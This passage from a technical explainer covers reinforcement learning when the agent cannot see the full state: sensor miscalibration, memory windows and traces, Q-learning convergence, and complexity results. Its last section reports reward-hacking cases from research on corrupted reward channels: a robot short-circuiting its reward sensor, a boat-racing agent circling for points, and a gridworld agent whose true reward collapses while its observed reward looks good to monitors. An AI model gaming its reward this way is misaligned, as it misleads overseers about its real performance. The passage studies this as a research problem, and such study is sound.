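This result applies to a lone agent that gets the information without penalty and uses it optimally. When other agents are present, being better informed can leave an agent worse off, because the others may respond to what it knows. If observing carries a penalty, the agent also has to weigh that penalty against the value of the information. Cassandra and colleagues use a well-known puzzle with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a large reward. The agent can listen, for a small penalty, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. In their computed solution, the agent keeps listening until it has heard the tiger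 on one side twice more than on the other, then opens the other door. A lead of one makes it only 85% sure where the tiger is, which is too low to risk opening a door, while a lead of two makes it 97% sure.

### A repair decision with a misjudged sensor

A change in an agent's belief changes its action only if the belief crosses a threshold. Suppose a machine has a fault with probability p = 0.5. Repairing a sound machine carries a penalty of 1, leaving a faulty one alone carries a penalty of 10, and the right choice carries none. For any p, the average penalty is 1 − p for repairing the machine and 10p for leaving it alone. The two are equal at p = 1/11, or about 9%. The agent should repair the machine whenever p is above that, as it is here.

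A sensor now reads "no fault". The agent thinks the sensor is 95% accurate, whether or not there is a fault, so Bayes' rule gives

p = (0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.05

The agent's estimate of the fault probability is below the threshold for repair, so it waits. But the sensor is actually 70% accurate, so the true probability of a fault is 30%. Waiting costs 3.0 on average, while repairing would have cost 0.7.

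The agent applied Bayes' rule correctly and chose the best action for its belief, but its model of the sensor, P(o | s), was wrong. The next table gives the average cost over both possible readings, including cases where the sensor reads "fault" and the agent repairs.

| True accuracy | Accuracy the agent assumes | Action after "no fault" | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor | – | Repair | 0.50 |
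| 95% | 95% | Wait | 0.275 |
| 70% | 70% | Repair | 0.50 |
| 95% | 70% | Repair | 0.50 |
| 70% | 95% | Wait | 1.65 |

An agent that knows its sensor is 70% accurate repairs whatever the reading, so the sensor neither helps nor harms it. An agent that trusts the same sensor too much does over three times worse than one with no sensor. The information then has negative value, which doesn't contradict the convexity argument, because that argument requires the agent's probabilities to be correct. An agent that trusts the good sensor too little loses much less here, giving up a saving of 0.225.

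An observation error becomes a decision error when it puts the agent's belief on the wrong side of a threshold, and the loss then grows with the distance between the true probability and that threshold. The size of the sensor error is therefore a poor guide to the damage. If the true accuracy were 92%, the probability of a fault after "no fault" would be 8%, and waiting would still be right, so the agent's mistake about its sensor would not change its decision. At 90%, the probability would be 10%, just over the threshold, and waiting would cost 1.0 against 0.9 for repairing. At 70%, waiting would cost 2.3 more than repairing.

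More readings can help correct a wrong belief, though how quickly depends on the sensor and the environment. If errors are independent, an agent that knew its sensor was 70% accurate would wait only after three "no fault" readings in a row, which lower the probability of a fault to 7%, while the overconfident agent waits after one.

Knowing the size of the errors also matters when an agent must learn what its actions are worth. *Online learning in bandits with predicted context* (Guo, Xu and Murphy, 2024) studies repeated choices in which the best action depends on the current situation, but the agent has only a noisy prediction of that situation. If the noise does not fade, the total loss of the standard algorithms grows in proportion to the number of decisions. The paper's algorithm also receives the variance of the errors, or an estimate of it, and its average loss per decision shrinks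 towards zero.

### Passing on the doubt

In many systems, a component interprets the sensor data before the agent receives it. A classifier might infer from smartwatch data that the wearer is probably stressed, and pass on only the label "stressed". This adds aliasing that was not in the sensor data, because the agent cannot distinguish a 51% chance of stress from a 99% chance.

Karine, Klasnja and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability*, measured the harm this does in a simulated health app that encourages people to walk. At each of up to 50 time steps, the simulated user was either stressed or not, with equal probability. The agent could send nothing, a general message or a message tailored to one of the two conditions. A message tailored to the correct condition added up to 200 walking steps, and a general one up to 50. A message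 tailored to the wrong condition added none and raised the risk that the user would abandon the app, which ended the episode. Frequent messages of any kind gradually lost their effect.

The agents learned with either DQN or REINFORCE, which adjusts the policy directly using complete returns. Some agents received the most likely condition, and others received its probability. The table shows how much more total reward agents earned when they received the probability, averaged over ten training runs, in the setting where wrong messages did the most lasting harm.

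| Classifier's error rate | Gain with DQN | Gain with REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 502 | 240 |
| 18% | 793 | 576 |
| 27% | 501 | 219 |
| 31% | 196 | 44 |
| 41% | −11 (no clear difference) | −74 |

At an error rate of 18%, the DQN agents averaged 2,577 with the classifier's probabilities and 1,784 without them, a gain of 44%. The classifier was equally accurate for both groups, but the agents behaved differently when it was unsure. Those that received probabilities increasingly sent nothing in these cases, while the others kept sending tailored messages and lost more users.

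Giving the agent the classifier's probabilities helps least when the classifier is either very accurate or very poor. If it is very accurate, there is seldom much uncertainty to report. If it is very poor, nearly all its predictions are uncertain, so the probabilities do little to separate the safe cases from the risky ones.

The limit of about 30% is specific to this setting. In a milder setting, wrong messages raised the risk of abandonment less, and the risk faded faster. There, DQN still gained 75 at an error rate of 41%, but Karine and colleagues found no statistically clear gain for REINFORCE at 10% or 31%. When each wrong message added very little risk, REINFORCE did slightly worse with probabilities at error rates of 27% and above.

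Those losses must come from REINFORCE failing to find the best policy that uses the probabilities, not from the information itself. An agent can work out the most likely condition from the probabilities, so the best policy with them is at least as good as the best policy without them. The rule that information never hurts assumes that an agent already uses its information optimally, but a learning agent first has to discover how.

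Karine and Marlin (2025) later explored a different remedy in *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant Described States*, using a language model to infer more about people's condition from their own descriptions.

Some agents in the 2023 experiments also could not observe two other parts of the state, how tired the user had become of messages and how close they were to giving up. With a perfect stress reading, hiding these cut the DQN agents' average reward from about 3,000 to about 1,500, while REINFORCE lost only a little. The effect of aliasing on learning depends heavily on whether the algorithm bootstraps, which DQN does and REINFORCE does not. In this simulation, the user's tiredness depended only on which messages the agent had already sent and when, so an agent that kept a record of its own actions could have calculated it exactly.

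## When past observations can make up for what is hidden

The user's tiredness in the health app was an easy case. Past observations usually give only partial evidence about what is hidden, so the agent has to accumulate it over time. How much of the past the agent needs depends largely on how quickly new observations correct a wrong belief.

### How many readings it takes to correct a mistake

The simplest hidden fact is one that never changes. Suppose a machine left the factory with a defect, but the agent is 99% sure it is sound (odds of 99 to 1). At each step, a sensor tests the machine and is right with probability q, which the agent knows. The sensor's errors are independent.

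By Bayes' rule, each correct reading divides the agent's odds by q/(1 − q), and each incorrect one multiplies them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns this into subtraction and addition. The agent starts with log-odds of ln 99 = 4.60 for the wrong answer, and even odds correspond to log-odds of 0. On average, one reading moves the log-odds towards the truth by

(2q − 1) × ln[ q/(1 − q) ]

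The factor 2q − 1 is the share of correct readings minus the share of incorrect ones. Dividing 4.60 by the whole expression gives the number of readings after which the average log-odds reach 0.

| Sensor accuracy | Shift from one correct reading | Average shift per reading | Readings to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.65 | about 2 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.34 | about 14 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.02 | about 229 |

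With the 55% sensor, the agent needs about 23 more correct readings than incorrect ones, and 229 readings yield on average 126 correct and 103 incorrect. For sensors this close to chance, halving the sensor's margin above 50% roughly quadruples the number of readings needed. An agent that starts 100% sure of the wrong answer never recovers, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

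### Filter stability

A filter is a rule for updating a belief from observations. It is stable if two different starting beliefs converge as the agent updates both on the same observations and actions. With a stable filter, the agent can discard old observations, because its beliefs from long ago have almost no effect on its current belief.

*Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs and Near Optimality* (Kara and Yüksel, 2021) describes two sources of stability: informative observations, as with the defective machine, and randomness in the environment. Suppose that at each step there is a 10% chance that a coin toss resets the hidden fact. The gap between any two beliefs then shrinks by 10% per step, even without a sensor. If one agent starts 99% sure of the fact and another 1% sure, their beliefs are less than 10 percentage points apart after 22 steps.

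By then, though, both are close to 50%. Filter stability makes a short memory nearly as good as a complete one, but even a complete memory may contain very little information about the state.

### Learning from a finite window

Kara and Yüksel apply this idea to Q-learning. Their agent treats a window of the current observation and the previous N observations and actions as if it were the state.

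The same window can follow many different histories, and its table entries average over all of them. Kara and Yüksel prove that the table converges if the hidden state settles into a single long-run distribution, π*, under the exploration policy, the agent keeps trying every action after every window, and the learning rate weights all visits to an entry equally. (*Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* covers this case under weaker conditions.) The learned values are correct for an agent whose belief just before each window is always π*, and the learning agent never has to calculate π* to find them.

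The loss from using this substitute has an upper limit. Kara and Yüksel write the problem in terms of costs to minimise, and compare the learned policy with the best policy that uses the whole history:

Expected extra cost ≤ [ 2C/(1 − γ) ] × (L₀ + γL₁ + γ²L₂ + …)

C is the largest cost of a single step, and γ is the discount factor. Lₜ measures how much the belief still depends on what came before the window that starts at step t. It is the average distance between π* and the belief that an agent with a complete memory would have just before the window, after both are updated on that window, under the policy that makes this average largest. Lₜ ranges from 0, if the window alone determines the belief, to 2, if the two updated beliefs have nothing in common.

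If every Lₜ is at most L, the limit is 2CL/(1 − γ)². One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up the errors at every step, and the other from the effect of each error on all later costs. The guarantee covers only costs incurred after the agent has filled its first window.

Under some conditions L shrinks exponentially with the length of the window, with L ≤ 2αᴺ, where

α = (1 − δ_T)(2 − δ_O)

Here δ_T is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action. It is 1 if the next state does not depend on the current one, and 0 if some pair of states can never lead to the same next state under the same action. δ_O is the smallest overlap between the distributions of readings from any two states. In one of Kara and Yüksel's machine-repair examples, δ_T is 0.5 and the sensor is 70% accurate, so δ_O is 0.6 and α is 0.7. With C = 4 and γ = 0.8, the extra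 cost is at most 400 × 0.7ᴺ.

A longer window brings the best window policy closer to the optimum but makes that policy harder to learn. The total cost in this example cannot exceed 20, so the guarantee is uninformative until N reaches 9. At N = 9, with two possible observations and two actions, there are 524,288 different windows. Kara and Yüksel quote an estimate for this learning rate that implies each further step of memory multiplies the training data needed by about 1,000.

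The guarantee is also quite pessimistic. In two of the paper's three examples, α was above 1, so the formula guaranteed nothing, yet the policy still improved with longer windows. The formula relies on randomness in the environment, not on the quality of the sensor. A more accurate sensor actually has a smaller δ_O and so a larger α, because a single informative reading can temporarily move two beliefs further apart. For the defective machine, δ_T is 0, so α is at least 1 however good the sensor is, even though two readings at 95% accuracy are enough to correct a serious mistake.

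### Why no method works for every problem

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) studies planning, where the agent knows every probability and reward and only has to compute the best policy. In an MDP this takes polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In a POMDP with a fixed number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Such problems probably take exponential time. Even with unlimited time to prepare in advance, the agent would probably still need too much time or memory to carry out the policy.

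These results apply to the worst case and to finding an exactly optimal policy. In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) point out that the simpler of the 1987 proofs uses problems in which the agent observes nothing about the state. They also note that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the 1987 result rules out only extremely accurate approximations. Later researchers proved that approximate planning is also PSPACE-hard, even with a fixed margin of error.

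Learning can be hard even when planning is trivial. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem that works like a combination lock. The agent starts in a good state, and at each step one particular action keeps it there. Any other action moves it to a bad state for the rest of the episode. The two states produce identical observations until the last step, when the agent receives a reward of 1 if it is still in the good state.

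Anyone who knows the lock's combination can enter it without looking, but an agent that has to learn it can only try whole sequences. With four actions and ten dials, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) compares the task to choosing among that many slot machines, because a failed attempt doesn't show which dial was wrong. Memory doesn't help, because the observations contain no useful information. If each observation showed whether the dials so far were right, the agent could solve one dial at a time and would need at most 31 attempts.

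### How informative observations must be

Golowich and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition called observability. It requires that, for any two beliefs b and b′ about the current state,

(distance between the readings they predict) ≥ κ × (distance between b and b′)

for some fixed κ above 0. (They write γ for this number, which here is the discount factor.) Each distance is the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities. In plain words, a single reading need not identify the state, but any real difference between two beliefs must show up as a difference in the readings they predict, and this must hold at every step.

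A two-state sensor with accuracy q has κ = 2q − 1, so κ is 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 for the three sensors in the table. Golowich and colleagues give the example of a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise, for which κ is 1/2. In the combination lock, κ is 0 until the last step.

They prove that an agent that starts with equal probabilities for all S states, and then updates correctly, approaches the right belief exponentially fast. After t steps, the average distance between its belief and the correct one is at most

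S × (1 − κ⁴)ᵗ

For two states, this guarantees a distance below 0.1 after 3 readings at 95% accuracy, 116 at 70% and about 30,000 at 55%. The figures are high because the theorem covers every possible set of transitions. That generality helps engineers, who can often add or improve a sensor but can seldom change how the environment behaves.

Because old observations soon stop mattering, a planner can consider only short windows of recent ones. Golowich and colleagues use this to find a near-optimal policy in quasipolynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. The running time is the number of possible observations and actions raised to an exponent that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size and with 1/κ⁴. Since 1/κ⁴ is 39 for a 70% sensor and 10,000 for a 55% one, a problem can meet the condition and still take too long to solve in practice. They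 also show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time method exists. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) extends the approach to agents that have to learn the probabilities.

Golowich and colleagues prove that planning can remain hard even when the sensor can distinguish any two states. For example, a sensor might always produce reading A in state 1, always produce B in state 2, and produce either with equal probability in state 3. Any two of these states can be told apart by how often they produce each reading. But if the environment keeps switching at random between states 1 and 2, the agent sees the same random mixture of A and B as it would in state 3, and no number of readings will tell it whether the environment is switching or staying in state 3.

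Liu and colleagues use a similar condition for learning, called weakly revealing. It requires any two mixtures of states with no state in common to produce distributions of readings that differ by at least some margin. Their algorithm keeps every model that fits the data reasonably well, follows the best policy for whichever of these models allows the highest reward, and discards models that stop fitting as data arrive. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/margin, and they prove that some dependence on the margin is unavoidable. Their guarantee limits only the amount of data needed, and each round of the algorithm includes a planning problem that may take exponential time.

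Both conditions, in their basic form, need at least as many possible observations as states. Liu and colleagues relax this requirement by using a sequence of m observations, rather than a single one, to reveal the state. In the corridor with the cheap sensor, for example, the reading "lower part" does not distinguish S2 from S3, but stepping down does, because the agent either gets the same reading again or leaves the corridor. The amount of data needed can grow exponentially with m, and Liu and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid this in general. The combination lock is the extreme case, where m is the length of the whole episode.

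### A simulated humanoid with missing readings

In *Success in Humanoid Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observation*, Wang and Chen (2025) removed groups of readings from the observations of a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for walking forward quickly without falling. The full observation has 348 numbers: 22 for position, 101 for velocity, 130 for mass and inertia, and 95 for force. They always kept the positions and removed one or two of the other groups. Their agent received a fixed number of past observations, which a neural network processed all at once.

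For comparison, they trained an agent on the full observation with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous movements. The table shows average reward over the last quarter of training, with five runs for each setting.

| Readings removed | Share of numbers left | Reward, 1 million steps | Reward, 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TD3) | 100% | 4,092 | – |
| Force | 73% | 5,017 | 5,776 |
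| Mass and inertia | 63% | 4,248 | 4,387 |
| Velocity | 71% | 3,658 | 4,573 |
| Mass, inertia and force | 35% | 4,537 | 5,176 |
| Velocity, mass and inertia | 34% | 975 | 2,978 |
| Velocity and force | 44% | 1,382 | 1,309 |

A missing reading does little harm when the remaining readings determine it. The robot's masses were fixed in these runs, so an agent could learn their effects without measuring them, and it could estimate a joint's speed from two successive positions. The number of readings left poorly predicts how well the agent will perform. With 35% of the readings, the agent did better than TD3 had with all of them, but with 44% it hardly learned to walk.

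Wang and Chen attribute that last failure to missing information, because position, mass and inertia do not fully describe the motion. But successive positions still provide information about speed, and the agent had managed without velocity when it had force readings. It may instead have failed to learn to use the information it had, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

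The results also do not show that removing readings helps. Wang and Chen did not report results for their own method with the full observation, so its advantage over TD3 may come from the network or from the past observations. TD3 was also trained for only 1 million steps.

In another test, they trained an agent while repeatedly changing the mass of the robot's upper arms. When they then changed the mass of one type of body part at a time by up to 50%, average rewards stayed between 5,493 and 6,698. An agent that never observes mass can apparently adjust to it from the way the robot moves.

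### What kind of memory works

Wang and Chen also tested two earlier methods based on recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past from one step to the next. With one group of readings missing, these methods scored only 525 to 1,284.

Recurrent networks did best in two other comparisons from the same year. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) compared types of memory on five Atari games. An LSTM, a recurrent design from the 1990s, did best, slightly ahead of a transformer and Mamba, a newer recurrent design. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025), a simulated walker with flickering observations did best with a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. When the researchers used other types of memory throughout the system, training collapsed. The best choice seems to depend on the task and the rest of the algorithm.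 Some agents gain nothing from memory even when past observations contain the information they need.

Windows are the easiest kind of memory to analyse, but they quickly become expensive. With three possible observations there are 59,049 windows of length 10 and about 3.5 billion of length 20. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, study a cheaper alternative, a running average of past observations:

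new trace = λ × old trace + (1 − λ) × new observation

Eberhard and colleagues' main example is a corridor in which a sign at the start shows which way to turn at the far end. Seven steps later, the sign still has a weight of about 0.05 in the average if λ = 0.9, but only 0.004 if λ = 0.5. In principle the trace can preserve the entire history, but the differences made by old observations become so small that only a very sensitive policy could use them. Eberhard and colleagues prove that traces have no real advantage over windows when λ is below 1/2. When λ is above 1/2, traces can need far less data than windows in some environments, including this corridor. In their experiments, agents with traces also learned to handle much longer corridors than agents with windows.

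The log-odds calculation helps explain why such simple memories can work. For a fact that never changes, the agent only has to add up evidence, which a linear memory can do exactly. In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) extend this to states that change predictably, where the memory transfers each state's running total to the state that follows it. If the environment departs from the predictable pattern with small probability, of order ε, a linear memory can still identify the current state with an error rate of order ε log(1/ε), which is as good as the exact belief achieves. The memory must then let old evidence fade, because evidence from before an unexpected change is misleading afterwards.

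An agent may not need to learn how to remember. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) gave recurrent networks random weights, froze them, and trained only the parts that encode observations and turn the memory into decisions. These agents recalled information over hundreds of steps and matched fully trained ones on most tasks, with about half to two-thirds fewer trainable parameters. A frozen memory can work if the agent's decisions stop depending on the memory's arbitrary starting contents but still depend on past observations. However, Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents with frozen memories failed at tasks that required counting.

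## What learning converges to when the observation is not the state

When Q-learning uses an observation in place of the state, its table of values may not converge, and if it does, the values may be wrong. The Markov property matters much more for getting the right values than for convergence.

### The classical conditions

Take an MDP with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. Q-learning is certain to reach its correct values if three further conditions hold:

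1. The agent never stops trying every action in every state.
2. The learning rates for each entry shrink, but not too fast: their sum is infinite, and the sum of their squares is finite.
3. The signal that the agent uses as its state has the Markov property.

The rates 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the second condition. Their sum grows without limit, so the agent can overcome any bad starting value. Their squares add up to about 1.64, so chance fluctuations fade. A constant rate fails because new random outcomes keep moving the entry by similar amounts.

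A designer can arrange the first two conditions. The observations must meet the third, which current theory still relies on. *Switching Theory for Q-Learning* (2026), for example, bounds the error after a finite number of steps, but only when the state is Markov.

When all three conditions hold, the exploration policy (how the agent picks actions while gathering training data) does not affect the final values. Singh and colleagues call this one of Q-learning's big advantages and argue that no algorithm for partially observable problems can keep it.

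### Convergence without the Markov property

Kara and Yüksel prove a more general result in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*. They replace the Markov property with a condition on long-run averages. Over all the times the agent observes o and then takes action a, the average cost must converge to some number C\*(o, a), and the fraction of those times followed by each next observation o′ must converge to P\*(o′ | o, a). The agent must also keep returning to every pair of observation and action, and the learning rate must be 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of visits to that pair so far.

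The table then converges, with probability 1 and from any starting values, to the solution of

Q\*(o, a) = C\*(o, a) + γ Σₒ′ P\*(o′ | o, a) minₐ′ Q\*(o′, a′)

This is the ordinary equation for an MDP whose states are the observations, whose costs are C\* and whose transition probabilities are P\*. It has a minimum instead of the usual maximum because the agent is minimising costs. The agent eventually solves this averaged model perfectly, but the model may describe the real environment poorly.

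The proof divides the error in the table into two parts. For the first, suppose the agent already had the correct limit values V\* for every next observation. Each target would then be the cost just incurred plus γV\*(o′). With a learning rate of 1/(1 + n), the table entry is a running average of these targets, which by assumption converges to Q\*(o, a). This part of the error therefore goes to zero, even if successive outcomes are strongly related.

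The second part arises because the agent uses its current estimates in place of V\*. If every estimate is within 10 of its limit and γ is 0.7, this adds an error of at most 7 to a target. After enough updates, every entry is within about 7 of its limit, then 4.9, then 3.4, and so on towards zero.

The usual proof uses the Markov property to show that the random part of each update averages zero given everything that came before. Kara and Yüksel's proof requires this part to average zero only in the long run, but it also requires exploration that produces stable averages. In the usual proof, exploration can vary freely as long as the agent keeps trying everything.

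Singh and colleagues had proved a version of this in 1994, for agents that use a single observation and explore in a fixed way. The averages in their equation are taken over the hidden states behind each observation, weighted by how often the agent is in each state. In their 2021 paper, Kara and Yüksel point out that the earlier work did not establish whether the limit was the solution to any MDP. They also prove a finite-window guarantee that bounds the loss when recent observations largely determine the belief, but the general theorem gives no such bound.

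Later work proves convergence in more settings but extends the guarantees about the quality of the result much less. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) shows that when an agent estimates a fixed policy's values with a linear formula instead of a table, learning still converges to the same limit as it would in an averaged MDP. *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) proves that soft Q-learning, a variant that keeps some randomness in its choice of action, converges with any form of memory. A gap remains between the limit and the best possible policy, and the paper notes that a general non-Markovian environment lacks the structure needed to bound it. As a remedy, it proposes treating the choice of memory as a separate optimisation problem.

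### A machine whose breakdowns cluster

Kara and Yüksel illustrate their theorem with a machine that is either working or broken. At each step, the agent sees the machine's condition and decides whether to repair it, but doesn't see a disturbance that comes and goes. When the disturbance is present, the machine will be broken at the next step whatever the agent does. Otherwise, a working machine keeps working and any repair succeeds.

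The disturbance, once present, persists to the next step with probability 0.6, and it appears with probability 0.1 when absent. Breakdowns therefore cluster in time. A broken machine costs 1.5 per step, a repair costs 1, and γ is 0.7.

During training, the agent decides on each repair by coin toss. In the long run, the machine and the disturbance are in each combination for the following share of the time:

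| Machine | Disturbance absent | Disturbance present |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 0.145 | 0.127 |
| Working | 0.655 | 0.073 |

Kara and Yüksel print 0 for the last of these, but their equations give 0.073, which makes the four numbers add up to 1.

A repair succeeds only if the disturbance is absent, so the agent learns a success rate of 0.145/(0.145 + 0.127), or 0.53, which is an average over different situations. Right after a breakdown, the disturbance is still present with probability 0.6, because it was present one step earlier, so a repair succeeds with probability 0.4. If the agent waits one step, the probability of success rises to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.6.

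When the agent observes only the machine's present condition, it learns to repair the machine whenever it is broken. In simulation, this policy has a total discounted cost of about 1.66. When Kara and Yüksel added the machine's previous condition to the observation, the agent learned to wait one step after a breakdown and then repair until the machine worked, which lowered the cost to about 1.59.

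Two successive conditions are still not a Markov state. A failed repair reveals that the disturbance was present at the time, so the chance of success falls back to 40% and the agent should wait again. But "broken, then broken" looks the same after a failed repair as after a deliberate wait. An agent that also remembers its own repairs can tell them apart. The model's equations give the expected cost from the moment of a breakdown:

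| What the agent remembers | Policy after a breakdown | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Present condition | Repair at every step | 4.74 |
| Present and previous condition | Wait once, then repair at every step | 4.42 |
| All conditions and its own repairs | Alternate between waiting and repairing | 4.34 |

The last policy is the best possible for an agent that can't see the disturbance. Memory improves performance by about 8% here, and one extra observation gives the agent most of that improvement. The example is mild. Learning converges in every case, so all of the difference comes from what the agent uses as its state.

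### How exploration changes the learned model

The success rate of 0.53 also depends on how the agent explored. If it repairs a broken machine with probability p during training, the model's equations give a learned success rate of

0.8 / (1 + p)

An agent that seldom attempts repairs leaves the machine broken for so long that the disturbance has usually gone by the time it tries one. An agent that attempts a repair at nearly every step makes many of its attempts just after a breakdown or a failed repair, when the disturbance is likely to still be present. The two agents therefore learn different repair success rates from the same machine.

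The next table shows the learned model's predicted cost of repairing at every step, starting from a breakdown. It includes a second case in which a repair costs 1.3 instead of 1.

| Repairs in training | Learned success rate | Predicted cost, repair at 1 | Predicted cost, repair at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.73 | 3.51 | 3.93 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 4.15 | 4.65 |
| 90% | 0.42 | 4.64 | 5.20 |
| True cost | – | 4.74 | 5.31 |

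Never repairing the machine costs 1.5 at every step, or 5.00 in total. When a repair costs 1, all three agents learn to repair, and their only mistake is to expect too low a cost. When a repair costs 1.3, the first two agents still learn to repair, at a true total cost of 5.31, while the third learns to leave the machine broken, which costs less.

This illustrates a conjecture by Singh and colleagues that Q-learning on aliased observations will not in general find even the best deterministic memoryless policy. More data from the same exploration policy would not help the first two agents, because their tables have already converged.

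An obvious remedy is to train the agent on the policy it will follow. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, recommend algorithms such as SARSA for this reason. SARSA works like Q-learning, but its target uses the action the agent takes next instead of the action with the highest estimated value. Its values therefore depend on the current policy. This is usually a nuisance in an MDP, but it helps when observations are aliased. An agent that always repairs a broken machine will learn a success rate of 0.8/2, or 0.40, which is correct for that policy.

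### Policies that never settle

The problem with this remedy is that the agent's policy changes as it learns, which changes the data. Suppose again that a repair costs 1.3. The agent trains until the values in its table settle. It then trains again, taking the best action according to the table 90% of the time.

The agent starts by mostly waiting, repairing 10% of the time. The learned model predicts a cost of 3.93 for repairing and 5.00 for never repairing, so the agent switches to repairing. It now repairs 90% of the time, its estimate of the success rate falls to 0.42, and the predicted cost of repairing rises to 5.20. The agent then switches back to waiting, and the cycle repeats because each policy generates data that make the other look better.

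Gordon described this kind of oscillation in 1996. Peshkin and colleagues also cite a proof that Q-learning can fail to converge on very simple non-Markovian problems. Neither result contradicts the convergence theorem, because the theorem requires the long-run averages to settle, and they don't if the agent keeps changing how it explores. If the agent updates its table gradually instead of in long phases, the values may settle where the two actions look equally good, while the policy keeps switching between them.

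No simple change to Q-learning is likely to remove these problems entirely. Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm guaranteed to find it has to assume something about the environment.

*Commit to the Bit* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2026) proposes one such assumption, along with a small change to how the agent explores. Its main example is a corridor whose squares all look alike. Suppose the corridor has five squares. From the start, the agent can leave on the left for a reward of −1, or walk right through the corridor, losing 1 for each square it enters and earning 5 when it leaves at the far end. Walking right is better because its total reward is 0.

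Let V be the learned value of being in the corridor and walking right. On a straight walk, the agent takes one in five of its steps from the last square, so the averaged model gives

V = (4/5)(−1 + V) + (1/5) × 5

The solution is V = 1, which is the true value at the corridor's entrance. Entering has a value of −1 + 1 = 0, so the agent correctly prefers it to leaving. But if the agent chooses left or right by coin toss at every step, it wanders back and forth near the entrance, and only one in 15 of its steps to the right starts from the last square. The same equation, with 1/15 in place of 1/5, gives V = −9, so leaving at once looks better.

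Eberhard and colleagues propose a remedy called Committed Q-learning, in which the agent chooses an action on entering a group of look-alike states and repeats it until the observation changes. In experiments with 1,000 training runs for each setting, it quickly found the best policy, while ordinary Q-learning made no progress even in very short corridors. They prove that Committed Q-learning reaches the best memoryless policy whenever that policy would stay the same if the existing entrances to each group of look-alike states were rearranged. Earlier guarantees required all the states in a group to have the same optimal values, which is not true of the corridor.

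Committed Q-learning chooses from a fixed list of options, which can include random mixtures of actions. Ordinary Q-learning yields a deterministic policy, but a random one can be much better when observations are aliased. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) addresses this by adding a term that favours random policies. The modified algorithm also converges, usually to a random policy, but its limit still depends on how the agent explored.

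### Corrupted observations during training

Xu and colleagues distinguish attacks on observations during training from attacks on a finished policy. The convergence theorem helps explain when harm from an attack during training outlasts the attack, and it applies equally to accidental faults.

Suppose a light is red or green with equal probability at each step, whatever the agent does. The agent earns a reward of 1 for pressing the button that matches the light and 0 otherwise. During training, its sensor reports the wrong colour with probability e. Pressing the colour the sensor shows then earns 1 − e on average, and pressing the other colour earns e.

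If e is always 0.2, the table converges and the agent learns to press the colour shown. Its estimated reward is 0.8 per step, which is correct for this sensor but too low for a good one. If e is always 0.6, the table also converges, but the agent learns to press the opposite colour, which is the best policy while the fault lasts. If an engineer repairs the sensor after the agent has stopped learning, the agent will press the wrong button every time.

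Learning can still converge when a sensor's fault varies over time. If the sensor is right during the day and reverses the colours at night, the averages settle at 0.5. The sensor is then useless to this agent, though an agent that could also see a clock could work out the true colour from every reading.

The averages never settle if the changes occur on ever longer timescales. Suppose the sensor is right for one step, reversed for two, right for four, reversed for eight, and so on. The share of correct readings so far then swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. The table swings with it, and the agent's preferred button keeps changing, so the agent has no averaged model to converge to. With a constant learning rate, the agent would follow each new phase after a delay, but its table would still never settle.

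### Corrupted rewards

An agent can also observe the state correctly but still receive a false reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models this by giving each state a true reward and an observed reward, which may differ. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum. In another, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same targets. It lost every race but scored about 20% higher than a winning strategy would have.

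Random errors in the reward that average to zero do little harm, because they cancel out over many visits to a state. The shower adds the same error every time, so more visits don't remove it. Q-learning still converges, but to the best policy for the observed rewards rather than the true ones.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 squares. One was a goal with a true reward of 0.9, and another had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The remaining squares had a reward of 0.1. After a million steps, the Q-learning agent's observed reward averaged 0.923 per step over 100 runs, but its true reward averaged 0.0085, so the training would have looked successful to anyone monitoring only the observed reward.

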